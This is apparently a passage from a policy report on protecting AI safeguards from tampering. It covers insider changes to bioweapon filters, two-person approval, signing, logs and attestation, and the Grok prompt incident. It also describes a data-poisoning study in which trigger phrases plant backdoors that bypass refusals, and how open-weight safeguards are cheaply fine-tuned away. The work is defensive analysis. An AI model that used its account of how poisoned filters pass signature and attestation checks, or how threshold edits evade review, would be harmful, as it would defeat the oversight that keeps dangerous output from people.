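If someone changes a filter after testing, it may no longer provide the protection that the testers found. Many of the people who could make such a change work for the company or one of its contractors, so keeping outsiders away is not enough.

### What someone could change

The chat service's control against biological weapons has at least seven parts, and different people can reach each of them. In a typical company, access might look like this:

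| Part | Who can change it | What would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Engineers who train and install the filter | The file's hash no longer matches the approved one |
| Threshold | Engineers who run the service | The live setting differs from the approved copy, or the filter blocks fewer messages |
| System prompt | Product staff and engineers | The text differs from the approved copy, or users see odd answers |
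| Policy text, which defines what the filter should block | Policy staff | A comparison of old and new versions |
| Exemption list, which names accounts the filter ignores | Engineers and account managers | The model answers more messages than the filter scores |
| Logs | Administrators of the logging system | Entries are missing or don't fit together |
| The model | The supplier | The model's answers to a fixed set of questions change |

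The classifier weights are probably the easiest part to guard, because they change only when the company installs a new version. Thresholds and exemptions change more often, usually for good reasons, such as a complaint from a biology teacher whose questions the filter keeps blocking, so a harmful change can look routine. A harmful change to the policy text weakens the filter only when somebody next uses the text to train it.

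The chat service can't compute a hash of the model it rents, because it never sees the weights. FINOS lists "model version drift" as a separate threat, since a supplier's update can invalidate the safety assumptions behind a customer's tests. Google expects companies that use someone else's model to protect its integrity only if they store it. By that standard, our chat service must protect its filter but has to rely on its supplier for the rest. It could at least ask for a contract that requires notice of every update.

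### Grok's system prompt

The best-known unauthorised change of this kind happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but the company admitted that someone had bypassed it.

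It was the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change. Both explanations come from xAI.

People noticed Grok's answers in May because they were public and strange. Ordinary users would not notice a weaker weapons filter, and the few people who benefited from it would have no reason to report it.

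xAI promised further checks on employees who edit the prompt, a team to watch for problems around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read and criticise each change. But they can't tell from GitHub whether the published text is the one Grok is running.

Publishing the prompt also doesn't stop the company from changing it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI made that decision itself, so no approval process would have stopped it. Change control doesn't protect the public from a company's decisions, because it only guards against employees making changes the company hasn't approved.

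### Approval that nobody can skip

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators to act together. It also recommends separation of duties, which means dividing work so that no person or team can make a far-reaching change alone. Both appear in Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*. At the chat service, a change to the filter could go through five steps:

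1. An engineer proposes the change and gives a reason.
2. An automatic test runs on the changed filter and attaches its results to the proposal.
3. A second person, from a different team, approves or rejects it.
4. A separate program installs the approved change. No engineer has permission to edit the live settings directly.
5. The program records the change in a log that neither person can edit.

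If people can get around step 4, as somebody did at xAI, the first three are only a request for good behaviour.

The second person should come from another team, because two engineers with the same launch date may both want a filter that blocks less. Waiting for another team's approval slows the work down, which is a problem when a faulty filter is blocking thousands of customers at night, so companies often keep an emergency route that skips approval. Using it should set off an alarm, and the change should expire after a few hours unless a second person confirms it.

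Two-person approval fails if both people agree to do the wrong thing, or if a manager can replace the one who objects. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That aim is sensible but hard to meet, since chief executives can usually change both the approval rules and the approvers.

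Contractors are insiders too, and a company may know little about them. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used its models for purposes outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed this means of access on the day it learned of it.

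### Signing the filter's files

A hash reveals that a file has changed, but someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. A digital signature makes this harder because the signer produces it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to produce new signatures.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a common format for signing AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that would work for the chat service's filter as follows:

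1. A signing program computes a hash of every file that belongs to the filter and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the whole list with the company's private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
3. Before loading the filter, the server checks the signature with the public key.
4. The server computes all the hashes again and compares them with the list. If any of them differs, it refuses to load the filter.

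The company decides what goes into the signed list, which can include settings files and datasets as well as weights. Changing a filter's threshold makes the signature check fail if the threshold is in a signed settings file, but not if the filter reads it from a database.

An insider who has the private key can sign an altered filter. Recording every use of the key where others can see it is a partial remedy. The documentation of *model transparency*, the project that develops the signing software, describes an optional service, Sigstore, that records signing events in a log nobody can rewrite. The company can then search the log for signatures it did not authorize.

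Signing also leaves a gap after the file has loaded. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (which writes internet standards), Sharif points out that signing covers stored files but not a model's answers, and says that no production system ties each answer to a particular model version. Anthropic has since come close with a prototype that runs on live traffic and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, as its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already caught one very rare, harmless fault.

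### Logs, and eleven months without filters

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or delete old ones. In a simple design, each entry carries a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If an administrator rewrites entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The administrator could recalculate them all, so someone independent, such as an auditor or a separate security team, has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the administrator can't change it.

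The chain protects only entries that were written. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, many of the outside firms that vetted these people couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the safeguards were meant to stop.

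Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about had become more likely.

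The result was the same as if someone had disabled the filter on purpose, though nobody appears to have attacked anything. The company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. An inventory like the table above is useful only if it covers every route to the model, including those the company's own staff and contractors use.

Comparing counts from two systems could have exposed the gap. One counts the messages the model answers, and the other counts the messages the filter scores. The two numbers should match, apart from approved exemptions. At Anthropic, the difference would have averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. Giving every exemption a named owner and an expiry date would also help prevent a flag created for one purpose from continuing to work unnoticed for another.

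### What attestation adds

A server that checks signatures is still under the control of its administrators, who could remove the check. Attestation puts part of the evidence in hardware that they can't easily alter. The details vary between products, but the process usually has these stages:

1. The manufacturer gives a security chip its own private key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. This hash is called a measurement.
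3. The chip adds each measurement to a running total: new value = H(old value ‖ measurement). Software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the chip a random number. This prevents anyone from replaying an old reply.
5. The chip signs the running total together with the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the total with the one expected for the approved version.

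If the totals match, the verifier lets the server handle customers' messages, for example by releasing a key that unlocks the filter's files. If they don't, it withholds the key and alerts the security team.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is effective. A filter that misses half of all dangerous requests will still pass attestation if it is the approved one.

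The server usually takes its measurements at startup, so they won't reflect a setting that the filter fetches afterwards. The measurements may also stay the same if an attacker exploits a flaw in the approved software while it is running. The comparison in the last stage relies on whoever decides which version is approved. If the engineers who run the filter also run the verifier, they can approve their own changes.

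### A threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.9

Suppose the chat service's filter gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Of 100 dangerous test requests, 95 score above 0.5 but only 60 score above 0.9. If an engineer tired of complaints raises the threshold to 0.9, the share of these requests that get through rises from 5% to 40%.

If the engineer proposes the change in the normal way, the second approver should catch it, because the attached test shows the eightfold increase. It gets harder if the engineer edits the live setting directly, and harder still if the approver agrees to the change:

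| Check | The engineer edits the live setting alone | Two people approve 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Never sees the change | Accepts it |
| Hash of the classifier weights | Still matches | Still matches |
| Signature on the settings file | Fails at the next check | Passes, because the company has signed the new file |
| Append-only log | Shows the change, if the settings system writes its own entries | Shows the change and both names |
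| Attestation that includes the settings | Fails at the next restart | Passes, because 0.9 is now the approved value |
| Test message that scores 0.7 | Gets through and raises an alarm | Gets through and raises an alarm |

When the engineer acts alone, the signature check on the settings file detects the change, provided the server repeats the check while it runs and not just when it starts. If the threshold is in a database that neither the signature nor the attestation covers, the company has to rely on the log and the test message.

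When two people approve the change, every record is in order, and the failed test message is the only sign of a problem. Technical protection against tampering can't solve this case, because it treats an approved change as legitimate. The company therefore has to keep measuring what the filter blocks.

A test message that scores 0.7 won't reveal a change in the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, so the company needs several test messages with different scores. The engineer shouldn't know which messages are tests, or he could put the account that sends them on a list for special treatment.

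A few known messages also can't replace the adaptive test that the filter originally passed. Automation may now make it practical for large companies to repeat that test after every change. Anthropic reports that its automated attack system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months.

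### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a filter by planting examples in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the number of examples needed to poison an LLM stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models impractical to poison.

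The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs of every combination and some extra variations in the amount of data.

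The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless output, because they could measure it during training. In a further experiment, closer to the chat service's problem, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-weight model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

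The study doesn't show that anyone could do this to a leading model today. Its largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers didn't check whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, a trigger switched the model's language from English to German, and more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

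They didn't test filters either, but the result is a reason to worry about filters. A poisoned filter could give a low score to any dangerous message that contained a certain phrase. Ordinary tests wouldn't find this unless a tester happened to use the phrase. The signature on the weights would be valid and attestation would succeed, because the company itself would have trained and approved the poisoned version.

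Spot checks on the training data also become less useful as the data grows. Suppose 250 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trigger in a filter, and a reviewer reads 1,000 examples chosen at random. In a set of 100,000, the reviewer has about a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned example. In a set of a million, the chance falls to 22%. In both cases, the reviewer still has to recognise the example as poisoned.

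Controlling where the examples come from is safer. Anthropic has language models write most of the examples for its Constitutional Classifiers, which gives outsiders fewer chances to tamper with them than collecting text from the web would. A company that retrains its filter on customers' conversations takes more risk, because some of those customers want the filter to fail. Signing the dataset reveals later changes, but not poison already in it. Training two filters on data from different sources should help more, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in both datasets.

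### RAND's five security levels

Most published work on protecting models from attackers concerns theft of the weights. The standard yardstick comes from the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a set of predictions about AI, summarises the resources behind each kind of attack:

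| Level | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations | Up to $10 million and about a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion and several years |

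The definition of SL5, the highest level, requires less certainty than that of SL3. A company at SL3 can "likely" stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while a system meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it would stop most top-priority operations.

There is no public inspection of companies' security, so the best evidence is informed opinion. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower. She co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, so she talks to their security teams, but she stressed that none of this information was public. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 and noted that a few of their measures came closer to SL4. If both estimates are right, companies have improved by less than one level in a year,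 while the models they guard have become far more capable.

Companies' own plans are consistent with this. Anthropic described the protections it introduced in 2025, including two-person authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave its network, as a defence against non-state attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, but its target for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 2027. SL5 is further off. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice doesn't reach it.

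A given security level may also become harder to maintain. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly strengthen less-resourced attackers. The $10,000 that bought a few weeks of one hacker's work in 2024 may soon buy capabilities closer to those RAND expected of a criminal syndicate.

The security levels are a less reliable guide to how well the chat service's filter is protected. Limits on outgoing data are a good defence against theft of the weights, because a thief has to copy an enormous file out of the building, but they don't stop someone inside from weakening the filter by changing one number. A company could therefore protect its weights very well and still let a single engineer raise the filter's threshold. SL3 and above account for insiders, but a standard for controls would need to address separately who can change them.

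### Code that AI agents write

AI agents now write much of the software that contains these controls. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists planted flaws in code and poisoned training data among the dangers the company assesses. An agent asked to make the chat service faster might weaken the filter by mistake, even if nobody has hijacked it. Thiergart argues that companies should treat such models as a new type of insider. That would mean letting an agent propose a change but not approve it, and keeping signing keys, logs and live settings out of its reach. People can't carefully read everything that agents write. A second model can help, but Yang found that AI judges tend to miss the same dangerous actions, which suggests that its approval shouldn't replace a person's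 for changes to a safeguard. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders.

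## Controls in models that anyone can download

Two-person approval, signed files and attestation work because the provider runs the computers that hold the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them runs the model on their own computers and chooses the software around it. The model then has no filters, account checks or monitoring unless they add them. A signature still lets an honest company confirm that its copy is the original, but it doesn't stop an attacker from altering a copy and using it.

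The attacker can also change the safeguards inside the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can restore abilities that refusal training had suppressed, at negligible cost. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples.

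A developer that has published its model's weights can't repair the controls in copies people have already downloaded, because it can't withdraw those copies or force their owners to update them. By contrast, when someone found a bypass for Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off and brought it back with a new classifier within weeks. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case for a universal standard. A duty to run a filter would fall on whoever runs the model, and that person may be the attacker.

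### How far open models trail closed ones

Removable safeguards would matter less if open models were weak. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models, both Chinese, with closed models released earlier:

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
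| 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The institute estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the network attack because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that the model's cyber abilities matched those of a closed model from four months earlier, while its overall abilities were closer to those of a model from six months earlier.

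These tests came before GLM-5.3, which the same Chinese company, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), launched in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the model could build complete software exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so many attackers wouldn't need to retrain it.

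Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells competing closed models, but others also rate GLM-5.3 highly. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

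### Chinese models in American companies

Ordinary businesses are also adopting open models. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their investigators studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

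According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, and a regulator trying to trace the models would find no contract or customer list. The lawmakers also say that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

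The committee chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their evidence that US companies use Chinese models is stronger than their evidence that the models cause harm. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. In the portions it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the three companies broke the law (*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

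The chairs also call for American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones. These would reduce dependence on China, but an attacker could remove their safeguards just as easily. The chairs estimate that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the most durable control that researchers have tested. *Deep Ignorance* trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text about biological threats from the data. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the filter removed about 8–9% of the data without harming performance on standard tasks. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. UK AISI, which took part in the research, reports that filtering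 can be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training.

Filtering takes longer to undo than refusal training because an attacker has to train the model on the subject instead of getting it to use information it already contains. But 10,000 training steps cost little on a model of this size. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. An amateur on RAND's scale of attackers could afford this, though many amateurs would lack the skill.

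Filtering may also leave much of a model's harmful knowledge in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for Anthropic's experimental models. The models kept their useful abilities, and their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, which left about two thirds of it.

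On 26 October 2026 UK AISI published results for a different kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues, who include several UK AISI researchers, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. These models learn patterns in protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effects of a mutation. A model that makes good predictions about viral proteins might also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so the team removed viral proteins from some of the training sets.

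The filter limited the models' gains on viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. AISI describes the filter as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

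The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for a much larger model. But even a hundredfold increase would leave it under $8,000, which is within reach of professional hackers on RAND's scale. Maiwald and colleagues also tried only one way of restoring the abilities, and a cheaper one may exist. They measured how well the models made predictions, not how much the models would help someone trying to cause harm.

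Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the missing data. Most protein data is public, so that cost is small here, but filtering could stay effective much longer where the data is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the most sensitive data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Yet Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological AI models other than frontier language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

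### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can also train a model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail. This would be an ideal control for open models, because it would be part of the weights that people download and would leave the model's knowledge intact for legitimate users. So far it has worked poorly. *Deep Ignorance* reports that methods applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of what the paper's filtered models resisted. A model that resists harmful retraining might also resist useful retraining, which would be a problem for the many companies that download a model in order to adapt it.

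Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer can still offer the complete model to trusted users. This would suit biology, where scientists have good reasons to want the deleted knowledge. An attacker with the right data could presumably still train that knowledge back into the public version.

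### Testing and delay before release

Since attackers can retrain an open model to cause harm, its developer should first fine-tune a copy the same way and measure what it can do. This shows how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. It doesn't make the model more resistant to tampering or reduce its useful abilities.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, which has about 117 billion weights, for biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model generally did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. That was a fair reason to think the release added little danger at the time, but the conclusion depends on how hard OpenAI's staff tried and how much attackers' methods have improved since.

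The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genomes, excluded many viruses from its training data. Outside researchers tested this control after the release, when nobody could withdraw the model. Maiwald and colleagues report that these researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some abilities that could be misused.

A standard that required such tests would have to specify a retraining budget, because a model that is harmless after $100 of retraining may be harmful after $10,000. It would likewise specify the hours of adaptive testing for a closed model.

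Staged release gives testers time to do this work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

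A two-week delay before release may be too short. UK AISI has said that a full expert test can take several weeks, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, when the weights were already public. A delay also prevents harm only if the developer will cancel the release after a bad result, or if someone else can force it to. Otherwise, it mainly gives defenders a little more time to prepare.

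### Controls at hosting platforms

Many people get open models through a company other than the developer. Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the files, and cloud companies run models for customers who lack the hardware. A distribution site can remove a dangerous model, but copies will remain elsewhere. Developers have published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face alone, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

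A cloud company that runs the model has more control because every message passes through its computers. It can use the same filters, account checks and monitoring as the provider of a closed model. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models at a scale that would threaten the country's security. But some attackers will probably rent access, since one long attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the prices UK AISI used.

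A rule for hosts would cover some people whom a rule for developers would miss. It wouldn't cover anyone who loaded the model privately on their own computers or on rented bare machines. No published experiment seems to have measured how much misuse such a rule would prevent, so it's hard to say how much a standard should rely on it.

### Should open models meet the same standard?

The main argument for a single standard is that attackers can choose which model to use, so strict controls on closed models achieve little if an open model of similar ability has none. Exempting open models would also reward developers for publishing their weights, since they would not have to pay for filters and tests.

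The same wording can't apply to both a chat service and a downloadable model, however. The catalogue entry for our chat service requires the provider to check every message, which nobody can guarantee for a downloaded copy. The required result, a success rate of at most 1%, could still be the same. Testers would measure it on the bare weights after retraining them with a fixed budget. A model that was poor at biology would pass, but with today's methods a highly capable one probably wouldn't. In practice, the standard would limit the dangerous abilities of any model that a developer could release openly.

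Critics of such a ceiling worry that developers in countries that ignored it, and companies that sell closed models, would take over the market. The House chairs already complain that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). One reply is that most customers don't need the dangerous abilities; Airbnb's assistant, for example, can help a guest without knowing how to grow a pathogen. That is less convincing for cyberattacks, because the skills for finding flaws in software overlap with those for writing it, and many companies want a model that writes software well.

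A ceiling on the capability of downloadable models would also restrict research. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and universities can study a downloaded model without asking its developer. Weaker models would stay available, and developers could share stronger ones by agreement. But developers would then decide who could examine the stronger models, and might turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass them.

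Defenders have perhaps the strongest objection. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of an attack, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well. Anthropic's alternative is to give trusted organisations early access, and they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a small firm in the middle of an attack is unlikely to have that access.

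There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which tools they used. The House chairs cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. We don't know whether the attacker would have failed without it. For cyberattacks, where defenders benefit from open models too, this evidence seems too weak to justify a ceiling. The case for one is stronger for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and filtering barely affects most users.

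Even a well-designed ceiling might be impossible to enforce. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it before it took effect. The best counterargument is that few companies can train a leading model, so governments would need to enforce a ceiling only on those companies, and only before release.

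Many of the developers that publish their models' weights are in China, which has its own reasons for supporting open models, including a shortage of computing power. But Chinese legal scholars are also discussing limits. One proposal would require developers to register basic models, undergo security assessments for frontier models and, in principle, keep the most sensitive ones closed. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed restrictions on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. None of this is law yet, and its purpose is to protect China's security, so any resulting limits may not match what other countries would want from a common standard.

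## Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI-generated content is already close to being a universal legal requirement. The European Union, California and China all require companies to mark what their generative models produce so that people can recognise it later. Marking is meant to limit deception, such as a faked video of a politician. It doesn't stop a model from producing anything, and it works only if somebody looks for the mark. Some attackers want to remove the mark from AI content, and others want to add it to content that no AI made.

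### A signed record in the file

The main standard for recording a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium. An image generator that follows it works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a short record stating that an AI system made the image, often with the time and the name of the tool.
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds it to the record.
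3. It signs the record with its company's private key, much as a developer signs a model's files, and stores the result in the image file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted companies, and computes the hash again to confirm that nobody has altered the image.

Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same format, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A valid signature shows who vouches for the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen.

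A record is hard to forge without a trusted company's key, but easy to remove. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that social media platforms often strip such records automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Taking a screenshot also removes the record. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person made the image.

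### A pattern in the choice of words

The chat service's answers are plain text, which has no file to hold a record, so the mark has to be in the words themselves. A language model often has several good choices for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do.

In a simple kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding words divide the model's vocabulary into green and red words, and the model slightly favours the green ones. The division keeps changing, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words and calculate

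z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. (Real systems count tokens.) The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. A usual threshold is 4, which an unmarked text would pass about once in 32,000 times if each word were green or red independently.

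With γ = 0.5, the test gives these results:

| Text | Green words | z | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| The same text after rewriting | 112 | 1.7 | No |
| 50 words, unedited | 35 | 2.8 | No |
| 1,200 words after rewriting | 672 | 4.2 | Yes |

The first and third texts have the same share of green words, 70%, but the shorter one has too few words to rule out chance. Rewriting reduces the share to 56%, which the test can still detect in a text of more than about 1,100 words. A watermark can therefore be harder to remove from a book than from a paragraph.

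### Google's SynthID

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. In an image, the watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that a matching detector can read. Google designed it to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026).

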